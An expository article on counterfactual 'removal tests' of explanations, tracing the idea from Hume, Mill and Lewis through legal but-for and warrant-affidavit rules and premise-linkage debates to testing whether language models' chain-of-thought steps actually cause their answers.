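# Counterfactual tests of explanations: removing a step to see whether the conclusion changes

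## What the removal test is and what it can show

A counterfactual test of an explanation removes or alters one of the steps said to lead to the conclusion, then checks whether the conclusion changes. Philosophers apply the idea to causes, lawyers to liability, and computer scientists to the written reasoning and inner workings of neural networks.

Take a loan officer who turns down an application and explains the refusal in three lines:

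1. The applicant's income is too low for the repayments.
2. She missed two payments on an earlier loan.
3. So the bank should refuse.

To test line 2, we give the officer the same file with a clean payment record. If he refuses again, he did not need the missed payments to reach a refusal, at least with the low income still in the file. It is harder to say whether they played any part in the first refusal. He may have added line 2 afterwards to make the letter look thorough. Or the payment record may have strongly influenced him the first time, and the low income was enough by itself the second time. If he approves the loan instead, the result is much easier to interpret, because it shows that his refusal depended on the missed payments.

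In the *removal test*, a tester removes or alters one step of an explanation and checks whether the conclusion changes. A *step* is any unit of the explanation that can be removed or altered on its own, such as a premise in an argument, a ground in a judgment, a sentence of a model's reasoning or a component of a network. The *conclusion* is whatever the steps lead to, such as a claim, a ruling, a belief or a model's answer. A step is *load-bearing* if the conclusion depends on it.

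### Faithful and plausible explanations

The test is useful because an explanation can convince its readers and still misdescribe how the conclusion was reached. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on explaining models that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it, with legal consequences.

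Explanations can help people without being faithful, so measuring how much they help doesn't test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that explains itself with a heat map, which scores each word of the input by its supposed importance. The map highlights random content words when the system's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of this system do better at their task because they trust the nicer-looking maps, which accompany the correct outputs. Yet none of the maps has anything to do with how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that asking people directly whether an explanation is faithful doesn't work, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

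The remaining option is to intervene on the system itself. One such test that Jacovi and Goldberg survey is *erasure*, in which the tester deletes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks as most relevant and expects the decision to change. They warn that erasure assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption they do not endorse. They also want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which means that a critic can always find some input on which the two differ.

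### From Hume to Lewis

The reasoning behind the test is much older than neural networks. Hume (1748), in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, first defines a cause by regularity, as an object followed by another, where objects like the second always follow objects like the first. He then restates this "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed", which is a different definition. A falling barometer regularly comes before a storm, so it roughly meets the first definition. It fails the second because the storm would still arrive if the needle were jammed. Hume did not develop the second definition further.

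John Stuart Mill turned a similar idea into a procedure. His method of agreement collects cases of a phenomenon and looks for the one circumstance they share. The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* gives the example of patients who differ in race, living conditions and most of their diet, but who have all gone without fresh fruit and vegetables. The method of difference, which Mill (1843) calls "a still more potent instrument" in *A System of Logic*, compares a case where the phenomenon is present with a case where it is absent. The two cases must be alike in every respect but one, and the investigator attributes the phenomenon to that one circumstance.

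A removal test is a form of Mill's method of difference in which the tester creates the second case by copying the first and deleting something. Everything else must stay the same, as Mill required, and this is harder than it looks. Suppose the loan officer's file also contains a credit score. Without the missed payments, that score should be higher. If the tester raises it, two circumstances have changed, but if the tester leaves it as it was, the file contradicts itself and the officer may react to the contradiction.

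The modern form of the idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 proposed to define causation through statements about what would have happened otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives his central definition. It concerns two possible events, *c* and *e*, that are distinct from each other. Event *e* *causally depends* on *c* exactly when both of these hold:

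- had *c* happened, *e* would have happened too; and
- had *c* failed to happen, *e* would have failed to happen as well.

When both events happened, the first condition holds automatically, so we only need to check the second, that *e* would not have happened without *c*. For explanations, this *counterfactual dependence* means that the reasoner reached the conclusion and would not have reached it without the step.

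Nobody can observe what would have happened, so Lewis needed a rule for deciding when a counterfactual statement is true. His rule compares possible worlds (complete ways things might have gone) by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If *A* were the case, *C* would be the case" is true when some world with both *A* and *C* is more like the actual world than any world with *A* and without *C*. It is also trivially true when *A* is impossible. In practice, applying the rule means making the smallest change that removes the event, keeping the past as it was, and letting things run on from there.

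Keeping the past fixed prevents the mistake of reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause and then forwards to a second effect. An example is the argument that if the barometer had not fallen, the air pressure could not have dropped, and so there would have been no storm. Lewis calls such a conditional *backtracking* and excludes it. People can make the same mistake with explanations, because a written step and the conclusion after it can both come from something earlier, such as an answer the writer already remembered.

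The definition also requires the cause and effect to be distinct. In the encyclopedia's example, you would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" and did not cause it. A step that merely restates the conclusion raises the same difficulty. Removing it necessarily removes the conclusion, so the tester learns nothing about how the reasoner got there.

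Lewis later added a version for processes that involve chance: *e* causally depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much lower than it actually was. Suppose someone turns up a dial that controls how likely a bomb is to explode, and the bomb explodes. Turning the dial counts as a cause even though there was a very small chance of an explosion at the low setting. Tests of language models need this version because many models generate words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. A tester therefore has to compare how often the conclusion appears with and without the step over many runs.

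Lewis thought that dependence between actual events was sufficient for causation but not necessary. So if removing a step changes the conclusion, that is stronger evidence that the step caused the conclusion than an unchanged conclusion would be that it didn't.

### The lawyer's "but for"

English courts use the same reasoning in negligence cases. Under the *but-for test*, they ask whether the claimant would have suffered the damage if the defendant had not breached their duty. *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* is a clear example. On the morning of 1 January 1966, three night-watchmen came to a hospital's emergency department and told a nurse that they had been vomiting since drinking tea at about five o'clock. The doctor on duty did not see them, but advised the nurse by telephone to send them home, where they could call their own doctors. One of them, Mr Barnett,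 died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued.

The judge found that the hospital had breached its duty. He then asked, in effect, what would have happened if the doctor had seen Mr Barnett, admitted him and started treatment. Even then, there was little or no chance that Mr Barnett would have received the antidote in time. Removing the breach would not have prevented the death, so the hospital was not liable. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, lists Barnett among the classic claims that failed on causation. Under the standard of proof it gives, the claimant must show that the patient would more likely than not have fared better with proper care, which it puts at 51 per cent or more. Losing a mere chance of a better outcome is not enough.

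### Necessity and sufficiency

In an explanation whose full set of steps is *S*, a step *s* is *necessary* if *S* yields the conclusion but *S* without *s* does not. A step, or a set of steps, is *sufficient* if it yields the conclusion without the rest of *S*.

Removing a single step tests whether that step was necessary, and only in the circumstances at hand. The missed payments were unnecessary for refusing an applicant whose income was already too low, but they might decide the outcome for an applicant with a middling income. The loan officer's second refusal also shows that the low income, together with whatever else was in the file, was sufficient for refusal. To find out whether the missed payments were also sufficient, a tester would need a third file with a good income and the missed payments. Lewis's notion of dependence likewise concerns necessity. It requires that the effect would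 not have occurred without the cause, but not that the cause guaranteed the effect.

### Support and cause

The verb "yields" in those definitions has two readings, and the same deletion can answer a different question under each:

- Is the conclusion still *supported* without the step?
- Would the reasoner still have *reached* the conclusion without the step?

A step can be necessary to justify an answer without having caused it. Suppose a woman knows by heart that 4 + 7 = 11, but her teacher wants to see the working, so she writes 4 + 7 = 4 + 6 + 1, then 4 + 6 = 10, then 10 + 1 = 11. If the middle line is deleted, the derivation has a gap, because nothing left on the page shows where the 10 came from. But that line didn't cause her answer. She knew the answer before she started writing and would have given it without any of the lines.

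A child who does not know the sum might write the same three lines while working it out, and if he could not get to 10, he would not get to 11. You cannot tell the child from the woman by rereading the page, because they differ in what each would have done without the step to 10. Her working is a good proof, but it is an unfaithful explanation if she offers it as an account of how she arrived at 11. A cause of an answer can also fail to support it. A man who answers 11 because it is his lucky number would have said something else without the superstition, but the superstition is no reason to think that 4 + 7 is 11.

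The two questions call for different evidence. A tester can judge support from the written reasoning alone, by checking whether the remaining steps still establish the conclusion. Judging cause requires information about the reasoner, ideally from running the reasoning again without the step. This is difficult with people. The loan officer who sees the same file a second time remembers refusing it, and nobody can return him to his earlier state. But the tester can restart a language model from the same text as often as needed.

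### What there is to remove in a language model

A language model produces text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it. Its *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an open model from OpenAI that has to add 204 and 443. The model splits the second number into 400, 40 and 3, writes 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644 and 644 + 3 = 647, and then answers 647. Since it computes its answer from text that includes these lines, it can use each result to compute the next. But it may also be able to work out the sum internally, in which case the lines could be like the woman's working for 4 + 7. Kang and colleagues picked three-digit addition because it is easy enough that the model might manage without the written steps. They test whether the model uses a step by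 changing a digit in it and checking whether the next result changes to match.

Researchers can intervene on a neural network's internal computation as well as on its text. The network turns an input into an output through layers of small components, and the numbers that a component produces for a given input are its *activations*. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the network as a causal graph with components as its nodes and the connections between them as its edges. The graph fully accounts for how any input becomes an output, and a researcher can overwrite any value in it. *Ablation* disables a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. *Activation patching* replaces the activation with the one that the same component produced in another run. In Mueller's example, the input is "The manager", after which "is" would be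 correct and "are" would not. The researcher also runs the network on "The managers", copies one component's activation from that run into the first, and measures how far the output shifts towards "are". The claim that the component matters comes from the researcher, not from an explanation the network gave, and patching tests that claim.

*Redundancy* can make all these versions of the test fail. If more than one step or set of steps could yield the conclusion, removing any one of them may change nothing, and the tester may dismiss a step that helped produce the conclusion. Mill had already admitted that his account of the methods assumed, for simplicity, that each effect has a single cause. Mueller argues that researchers who study networks by counterfactual intervention miss some causes entirely because several were sufficient at once.

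## Removing a premise from a written argument

Written arguments are the easiest place to use the removal test, because the tester can list everything the author offers in support of the conclusion. The test asks whether the remaining premises still support that conclusion. It doesn't tell us why the author believes it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the conclusion and every premise the author gives for it.
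2. Add the unstated premises that the argument relies on.
3. Delete one premise and leave the others as they were.
4. Judge how well the remaining premises support the conclusion, and compare this with the support before the deletion.

The tester then puts the premise back and moves on to the next one.

An example from Goddu (2007), *Walton on Argument Structure*, shows why step 3 needs care. The argument is that George should not drive home tonight because he is very tired and the water on the roads has frozen. A further premise, that the temperature has dropped below freezing, supports the claim that the water has frozen. If the tester deletes only that claim, readers will still infer it from the temperature. To remove a premise that the text argues for, the tester must also remove the argument for it.

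Juries do something similar when a witness retracts his testimony. Conway (1991), in *On the Distinction between Convergent and Linked Arguments*, imagines a trial in which three witnesses place Ms Goodbody at the corner where a man was stabbed on Tuesday. One of them then realises that he was there on Monday, not Tuesday, and takes back his statement. The jurors drop his testimony and weigh what is left. The case against her is weaker, but the other two witnesses still support it.

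### Linked and convergent premises

The effect of a deletion depends on how the premises fit together. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces the usual way of describing this to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas, who refined an older idea of Monroe Beardsley's. Premises are *linked* if they support the conclusion only in combination, and *convergent* if each supports it separately. The philosopher Robert Yanal illustrated the difference with two arguments about where a woman is. In the linked argument:

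- She is either in the study or in the kitchen.
- She is not in the study.
- So she is in the kitchen.

In the convergent argument:

- She usually goes to the kitchen at about this time to make tea.
- I have just seen her walking towards the kitchen.
- So she is in the kitchen.

If we delete "She is not in the study", she could be in either room, but if we delete the tea habit, the sighting is still a good reason to look in the kitchen. Douglas Walton, who surveyed the subject in his 1996 book *Argument Structure*, thought that critics needed to distinguish linked from convergent arguments because they can defeat a linked argument by refuting one premise but have to refute every premise of a convergent one.

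The condition "only in combination" is too strict. Conway considers an argument just like the linked one, in which a woman is either in the living room or in the bedroom, and is not in the living room. The either-or premise by itself makes the bedroom 50 per cent likely. Ruling out the living room, by itself, makes every other room slightly more likely. So each premise gives some support on its own, even though this is a standard example of a linked argument. Logicians have proposed several tests to define linking more exactly.

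### The rival tests

The tests differ in what they do to a premise and in what they look for afterwards:

- **Suppose the premise false.** The premises are linked if the conclusion then has no support, or, in a looser version, not enough support.
- **Suppress the premise**, treating it as neither true nor false. The same two versions exist.
- **Ask whether the other premise is still relevant** to the conclusion by itself. If it is not, the premises are linked.
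- **Compare joint and separate support.** The premises are linked if together they give much more support than their separate contributions add up to.

*Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures* (Yu and Zenker, 2022) sets out five such tests that Walton collected. Four of them either treat a premise as false or suppress it, then check whether the conclusion is left with either no support or insufficient support. The fifth compares the premises' joint support for the conclusion with their separate support.

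The tests can give different results for the same argument. In one of Conway's examples, Nadine lays eggs and suckles her young, so she is a platypus. Each premise is relevant by itself, so the argument is convergent by the relevance test. But each gives very little support alone, since many animals lay eggs and many suckle their young. Together they leave only the platypus and the spiny anteater, so the argument is linked by the test that compares joint and separate support.

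The result also depends on whether the tester examines a premise in isolation or deletes it from the whole argument. With two premises the two tests are equivalent, because deleting one premise isolates the other. Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, shows the difference with an argument that has twenty-six premises: Queen Anne is rich, Queen Beatrix is rich, and so on to Queen Zenobia, so all queens are rich. A single rich queen is poor evidence that all queens are rich, so a test that examines the premises one at a time classifies them as linked. But if we delete Queen Beatrix, twenty-five rich queens remain and the support hardly changes. Vorobej prefers deletion because critics normally attack one premise while leaving the others in place.

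His own TRUE test ("type reduction upon elimination") classes support as conclusive, partial or none. An argument is linked if deleting at least one premise lowers the type of support. Deleting "She is not in the study" reduces conclusive support to partial, so that argument is linked. Deleting the premise about the tea habit still leaves partial support, so that argument is convergent. Both results are as expected, but with only three types, the test cannot detect a fall from strong to weak partial support.

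Walton found that all the tests he surveyed conflicted with each other or with intuition in some cases. He preferred the comparison of joint and separate support, but only as one of four kinds of evidence. The other three are the logical form of the argument, words such as "here is another reason", and the context. Goddu objects that Walton's theory is at best unfinished, because Walton doesn't explain what to do when these kinds of evidence conflict.

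### Yanal's ordinary sum

The comparison needs a way to add up separate supports, and we can't simply add the percentages. If one premise makes the conclusion 80 per cent likely and another makes it 75 per cent likely, the total would be 155 per cent. Yanal proposed that each premise removes a share of the uncertainty that the others leave. If the conclusion has probability *p*₁ given one premise and *p*₂ given the other, their *ordinary sum* is

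*p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂

An argument is convergent if the probability of the conclusion given both premises equals the ordinary sum, and linked if it is greater. The ordinary sum is the probability the conclusion has given one premise, plus the share of the remaining uncertainty that the other premise removes. In the study argument, Yanal's figures give an ordinary sum of 0.55, but the premises together make the conclusion certain, so the argument is linked. In the tea argument, he supposes that she goes to the kitchen at this time on four days out of five, and that the speaker is right about what he sees 75 per cent of the time. Her habit gives the conclusion a probability of 0.8, leaving 0.2 of uncertainty. The sighting removes three quarters of that, or 0.15, so the ordinary sum is 0.95.

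Goddu (2003), in *Against the "Ordinary Summing" Test for Convergence*, checks this by counting cases. Suppose that on 100 occasions at her usual tea time, she is in the kitchen on 80, and the speaker sees her heading there on 60 of those 80. On the other 20 occasions she is somewhere else, but on 5 of them he wrongly thinks he sees her heading for the kitchen. So he reports a sighting on 65 occasions, and she is in the kitchen on 60 of them, or about 92 per cent, which is less than 95 per cent. By Yanal's own test, his model example of a convergent argument is therefore neither convergent nor linked.

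The formula does work for some arguments. Conway describes two sharpshooters who each fire once at Herman, one hitting 80 per cent of her targets and the other 90 per cent. If their shots are independent, the chance that at least one hits him is 98 per cent, which is the ordinary sum. According to Goddu, this is because the shots are possible causes of the conclusion, while the habit and the sighting are only signs of it. We can count the cases in which a particular woman's shot hit Herman, but seeing someone walk to the kitchen doesn't cause her to be there.

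Even causes may affect each other. In another of Conway's examples, Harvey handles cobras with his bare hands and drinks antifreeze for breakfast. Of people who handle cobras this way, 80 per cent die young, as do 90 per cent of people who drink antifreeze. The ordinary sum gives Harvey a 98 per cent chance of dying young. But if antifreeze turned out to be a mild antidote to cobra venom, perhaps only 60 per cent of people with both habits would die young. Removing the cobra premise would then raise the support for the conclusion from 60 to 90 per cent.

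Yanal's defenders could revise the test so that an argument is linked only if the joint support is significantly greater than the ordinary sum. Walton favoured this version. Goddu tries it on an argument that looks clearly convergent: the mail came today and Tom went to work, so it is a weekday. Suppose the mail comes only on Wednesdays and Saturdays, and Tom works every Sunday but only one weekday in a hundred. Separately, the premises give the conclusion support of about 0.5 and 0.05, with an ordinary sum of 0.52. Together they make it certain that today is a weekday, because Wednesday is the only day when both can happen. The increase of 0.48 is larger than the 0.45 in the study argument.

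Goddu can also make the jump in probability smaller in the study argument. Suppose the woman is a widow who hardly ever enters the study because it reminds her of her husband. Then "She is either in the study or in the kitchen" already makes it 99 per cent likely that she is in the kitchen, and the other premise adds almost nothing. No fixed threshold can classify both arguments correctly under all circumstances. He concludes that the probabilities have little to do with whatever makes us see one argument as linked and the other as convergent.

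### The tea argument in odds

We can still use probabilities to run the removal test, provided we combine them correctly. For signs such as the habit and the sighting, it is easier to work with odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a premise is how many times more probable the premise is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Let the odds that she is in the kitchen be 1:1 before we hear any evidence. Give the tea habit a likelihood ratio of 4 and the sighting a ratio of 3, and assume that they are independent, both when she is in the kitchen and when she isn't. We can then multiply:

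1 × 4 × 3 = 12

Odds of 12:1 correspond to a probability of 12/13, or 0.92, which matches Goddu's count of 60 cases in 65. Suppose we accept the conclusion if its probability is above 0.7. To delete a premise, we leave its ratio out of the multiplication. To suppose the premise false, we replace its ratio with the ratio for its falsity, which we can set at 1/4 for the habit and 1/3 for the sighting.

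| What the tester does | Odds | Probability | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both premises | 12:1 | 0.92 | Yes |
| Delete the habit | 3:1 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Delete the sighting | 4:1 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Delete both | 1:1 | 0.50 | No |
| Suppose the habit false | 3:4 | 0.43 | No |
| Suppose the sighting false | 4:3 | 0.57 | No |

Deleting either premise alone does not change the verdict. A tester who recorded only "accept" or "reject" would conclude that neither premise mattered, although deleting both would leave us with no more reason to look in the kitchen than anywhere else. A verdict based on a threshold does not show how much each premise contributes. Deleting the premise about the habit greatly weakens the support for the conclusion, raising the chance that we are wrong from 8 per cent to 25 per cent.

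The result also depends on the threshold. At 0.78, deleting the habit would change the verdict but deleting the sighting would not; at 0.9, either deletion would change it. The tester should therefore record the support before and after each deletion as well as the verdict. Few real arguments include likelihood ratios, and Goddu warns that guessed probabilities easily lead to errors. But even a rough scale such as "strong, moderate, weak" will show some losses of support that a yes-or-no verdict misses.

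### Deletion, denial and doubt

Deletion and denial gave different results in the table because deleting the tea habit only removes it from our evidence, while supposing it false adds the information that she has no such habit. That information counts against her being in the kitchen. A tester who asks "What if that weren't true?" is running the denial test, even if he thinks he has only removed the premise.

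How much denying a premise differs from deleting it depends on the premise. If the truth of a premise is evidence for the conclusion, its falsity must be evidence against the conclusion, but sometimes only very weak evidence. Suppose that 4 per cent of guilty suspects confess, and 1 per cent of innocent ones. A confession then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of guilt. But 96 per cent of guilty suspects and 99 per cent of innocent ones do not confess, so the absence of a confession has a ratio of about 0.97. Because this is close to the neutral value of 1, denying that the suspect confessed has almost the same effect as deleting the premise.

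At the other extreme, denying a premise can refute the conclusion. If "Queen Beatrix is rich" is false because she is poor, then not all queens are rich, even if the other twenty-five premises are true. Vorobej notes that the premises about the queens would therefore count as linked under the denial test but convergent under the deletion test.

A premise can also be false in more than one way. Conway considers someone who has seen many green frogs in his garden, including one last Wednesday, and concludes that all the frogs there are green. If the report about Wednesday is false, he may have seen a brown frog or no frog at all. Only a brown frog would count against the conclusion. Conway accuses Thomas of treating every failed confirmation as a counterexample. Before running a denial test, we have to say what is true instead of the premise.

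Many criticisms of a premise don't show that it is false. Some show only that it is too controversial to rely on. Vorobej thinks we should then stop counting the premise as evidence, which amounts to deleting it. Hitchcock disagrees. His example is an argument that physicians should not deceive their patients, which includes a general principle about when deception is unjustified. If we doubt the principle, he says, the argument gives weak support at best, but a version that never mentioned the principle might give moderate support. One possible reason is that readers of the shorter version fill the gap with a principle they find more acceptable. If so, they are no longer judging the argument that the tester gave them.

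### Valid arguments and idle premises

A deductive argument is *valid* if there is no possible situation in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. To test whether a premise is necessary for validity, we delete it and look for such a situation. Without the premise "She is not in the study", one exists because she could be in the study, so the premise was necessary.

A premise that does no work can never make a valid argument invalid. Adding a premise only narrows down the situations in which all the premises are true. If none of those situations made the conclusion false before, none can do so afterwards. Hitchcock gives the example of an argument that there is no life on Mars:

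- Life on Mars would put the planet's atmosphere into an unstable equilibrium.
- The Martian atmosphere is not in that state.
- Mars is an asteroid.
- So there is no life on Mars.

The claim about the asteroid is false, but the two claims about the atmosphere prove the conclusion without it. So a false premise in a valid argument is not necessarily a reason to reject the conclusion. A critic who finds one should delete it and check whether the rest of the argument is still valid.

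But a premise can support a conclusion even if the argument stays valid without it. Suppose someone argues that cats are a nuisance because they have fleas and anything with fleas is a nuisance, and also because they are sneaky and anything sneaky is a nuisance. We can delete any one of these four premises and the argument remains valid, because the other pair still proves the conclusion. Each pair is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it proves the conclusion but would not if either premise were removed, whereas the asteroid premise belongs to no such set.

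Vorobej says that we can remove any one premise from a valid argument and leave it valid only if the conclusion is necessarily true or the premises divide into separate sets that each prove it. But overlapping sets can also make this possible. Suppose one witness saw Ann and Bob at a party, another saw Bob and Carol, and a third saw Ann and Carol. Any two of these reports prove that all three people were there, but no single report does, so we can't divide the reports into separate sets that each prove it.

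Readers can spoil the test by restoring what the tester has deleted. Yu and Zenker use this argument:

- His swimming suit is wet.
- A wet swimming suit implies that he has been swimming.
- So he has been swimming.

If we delete the middle line, most readers will supply it without realising, because they already associate wet swimming suits with swimming, and will report that the argument is as good as before. The tester then wrongly concludes that the line was unnecessary. If readers are allowed to restore whatever is missing, even the clearest linked premises will seem to support the conclusion separately.

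To avoid this, the tester should add the unstated premises once, before the first deletion, and then allow no more. In Goddu's procedure for evaluating arguments, by contrast, the analyst may remove a bad premise and then look for further unstated premises that could rescue the conclusion. This is reasonable if we want to know whether the conclusion is defensible, but it defeats a removal test. For deductive arguments, a simple precaution is to replace the subject matter with letters. Readers who see "He is *F*, so he is *G*" can't fill the gap from background knowledge, so they will notice that something is missing.

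### Structure before strength

Every test for linked premises described so far relies on how support changes. Yu and Zenker object that analysts are supposed to work out an argument's structure before they judge its strength, but these tests require them to judge the strength first.

They add that the answer depends on assumptions about the premises that stay in place. Suppose someone offers a man's wet swimming suit and plastered-down hair as two separate signs that he has been swimming. If we doubt the claim about his hair and then suppose that his suit is dry, the conclusion has too little support. By the insufficient-support test, the signs are therefore linked, although the argument looks convergent.

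The objection was familiar by the 1990s, and Vorobej answered an early version of it. He says that if it succeeds, it applies to all the tests, not only his. More importantly, he thinks it fails because evaluation has several stages. A critic can see from a rough judgment of support that an argument is linked, and then look for a single weak premise. Yanal also accepted that his test couldn't come before evaluation, and claimed that every test based on support had the same problem.

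Goddu (2003), in *Commentary on Yanal*, replies that Yanal gave no argument for this claim, and that a test by James Freeman might be an exception. Freeman asks whether an accepted rule of inference leads from each premise alone to the conclusion. Yu and Zenker think that Freeman's test fails too. The wet suit and the plastered-down hair count as separate reasons only if we accept a rule that leads from a wet suit to swimming. But then the wet suit is also relevant by itself in the argument that states this rule as a premise, so that argument no longer counts as linked under Freeman's test.

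To find out whether an argument depends on a premise, we judge how well the argument supports its conclusion with and without that premise. We don't need to decide first whether the premises are linked or convergent. The objection matters if someone needs to know the structure before judging the strength, so it doesn't affect this test.

Hitchcock doubts that every argument can be correctly labeled linked or convergent. He thinks the distinction applies primarily to the ways premises can support a conclusion, and only indirectly to arguments. When the case for grouping the premises is about as strong as the case for separating them, there may be no correct label. He calls the search for a test based on removing or falsifying premises futile. But he still finds the distinction useful for weighing pros and cons. In an argument against capital punishment, for example, it helps us remember to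 judge the cruelty of the penalty separately from the risk of executing an innocent person.

Goddu (2006), in *Against Making The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, sees no use for the distinction, not even the one Walton gave. He argues that a critic can't tell from an argument's structure which premise to attack. In his example, the premises are that a die is red and that it shows an odd number, and the conclusion is that it is a cube. Which premise the critic must refute depends on what other dice there are. Goddu's own collections of dice don't quite work, because in all of them only a cube can show an odd number, so the odd number alone proves the conclusion. We can repair the example by making the dice that aren't cubes tetrahedra (pyramids with four faces), with only even numbers on the red ones and only odd numbers on the blue ones. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it.

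| Dice | Probability of a cube if we delete "red" | Probability of a cube if we delete "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red cube, 8 red tetrahedra, 8 blue tetrahedra | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 8 red cubes, 1 red tetrahedron, 1 blue tetrahedron | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 8 red cubes, 1 red tetrahedron, 10 blue tetrahedra | 0.29 | 0.89 |

With both premises, the die is certainly a cube in all three cases. If we accept conclusions with a probability above 0.7, deleting either premise changes the verdict in the top row, neither deletion changes it in the middle row, and only deleting "red" changes it in the bottom row. If we require 0.95 instead, deleting either premise changes the verdict in every row. The argument is worded the same way in all three cases, so a tester who has only the wording can't tell which premise is necessary. The answer also depends on the background facts and on how much support the conclusion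 needs.

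## Removing a ground from a legal decision

Judges and officials give grounds for their decisions, and a court may later find that one of those grounds was false, unlawful or unnecessary. American courts have working rules for deciding what follows. The rules look alike but answer different questions:

- Lawyers use Wambaugh's inversion test to work out which of a court's statements of law have *authority* over later courts.
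- Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a judge checks whether a police officer's sworn statement still *supports* a search without its false parts.
- Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, a court decides whether an employer would *in fact* have acted the same way without an unlawful reason.

### Reversing a rule of law

Courts follow an earlier decision when the new case is the same as the old one. Deciding when two cases count as the same is one of the main philosophical problems of precedent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*. Lawyers also have to decide which parts of the old judgment bind later courts. The rules of law that decided the case, called its *holdings*, are binding. Anything else the judge wrote about the law is *dictum*, which later courts may ignore.

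The American law professor Eugene Wambaugh gave students a way to tell holdings from dicta in *The Study of Cases* (1892):

1. State the proposition of law that the case is supposed to establish.
2. Reverse its meaning, for instance by inserting "not".
3. Ask whether the court could have made the same decision if it had accepted the reversed proposition.
4. If it could, the case is not a precedent for the original proposition. If it could not, the case is a precedent for it.

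We can apply Wambaugh's inversion test to *Barnett*, the case of the poisoned night-watchman. The judge held that the hospital owed Mr Barnett a duty of care, but his widow lost because proper treatment would probably not have saved him. If emergency departments owed no duty to people who arrive ill, she would still have lost, so by this test *Barnett* is not a precedent for the duty. If a hospital were liable even when its breach made no difference, she would have won, so *Barnett* is a precedent for the rule about causation. Yet in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), the UK Supreme Court cited *Barnett* as authority for the duty. The test only identifies what later courts have to follow, and they can also adopt a dictum they find convincing.

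The test also does not determine how broad a holding is. "A hospital is not liable unless its breach caused the harm" passes, and so does the same sentence about any defendant, because reversing either proposition would have changed the result.

### When a court gives two grounds

The inversion test fails when a court gives two grounds that would each have been enough. In *Angel v. Bullington* (1947), a Virginian had sold land to a man from North Carolina, who stopped paying. The seller sued for the balance in North Carolina's courts and lost, because state law barred such claims. He then sued in federal court in the same state. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him on two grounds. The earlier judgment prevented him from suing again, and a federal court that hears a case only because the parties come from different states can't grant a remedy that the state's own courts refuse.

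The plaintiff still loses if we reverse either the rule about suing twice or the limit on federal courts, because the other is enough to defeat his claim. By Wambaugh's test, the case is therefore a precedent for neither rule, although the Court relied on both. The test implies that a judge who gives two sufficient reasons for a decision settles less law than a judge who gives only one.

Courts avoid this result by treating both grounds as *alternative holdings*. In *Woods v. Interstate Realty Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court relied on *Angel*'s limit on federal courts and held that when a decision rests on two or more grounds, none of them is dictum. The House of Lords took the same view of English precedent in *Jacobs v London County Council* (1950).

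Lawyers are less sure what to do when the same parties return to court and one wants to reargue an issue from the first case. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Judgments* (1982) recommends that if a trial court made two findings, and either alone would support its judgment, neither should bind the parties in a later case. The judge may have given less thought to a finding he didn't need. The loser also had little reason to appeal against one finding if he would still lose on the other. But if an appeal court upholds both findings, both bind. American courts disagree about whether to follow this advice.

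### Striking false statements from a warrant application

American police usually need a warrant from a magistrate to search a home. The magistrate must first find *probable cause*, roughly a fair chance that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The officer sets out the facts in an *affidavit*, a written statement made under oath. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a defendant could later challenge the truth of that statement.

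In March 1976, a woman in Dover, Delaware, told police that a man with a knife had sexually assaulted her at home. Two detectives applied for a warrant to search Jerome Franks's apartment for the knife and the clothes she had described. In paragraphs 15 to 17 of their affidavit, they swore that two men at the youth center where Franks worked had told them in person that he normally wore a white thermal undershirt and a brown leather jacket, and often a dark green knit hat. These resembled the attacker's clothes. Franks's lawyer wanted to call the two men to testify that the detectives had never interviewed them. He said they might have talked to another officer, but that what they told that officer was "somewhat different". The Delaware courts refused to examine the claim because they didn't allow defendants to challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit.

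The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that absolute ban and set out a procedure:

1. The defendant points to the statements that he says are false and offers evidence that the officer lied or recklessly disregarded the truth. Carelessness and honest mistakes don't count.
2. The judge sets those statements aside. If the rest of the affidavit still shows probable cause, the challenge fails without a hearing.
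3. If the rest is insufficient, the judge holds a hearing. The defendant must then show that the officer more likely than not lied or was reckless.
4. If he succeeds, the warrant is void and the prosecution can't use what the police found.

The judge runs the removal test first. If the statements make no difference to probable cause, the court doesn't need to find out whether they are false.

Franks's case then went back to Delaware. In the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Franks v. State* (1979), the judges assumed that he had met the requirements for a challenge and struck out paragraphs 15 to 17. They listed what was left:

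- Franks lived a short distance from the woman's home and within sight of it.
- Six days earlier, he had sexually assaulted someone else at his apartment.
- His physical description matched the attacker's.
- When police arrested him over the earlier assault, he said he thought the charge concerned the woman in this case.
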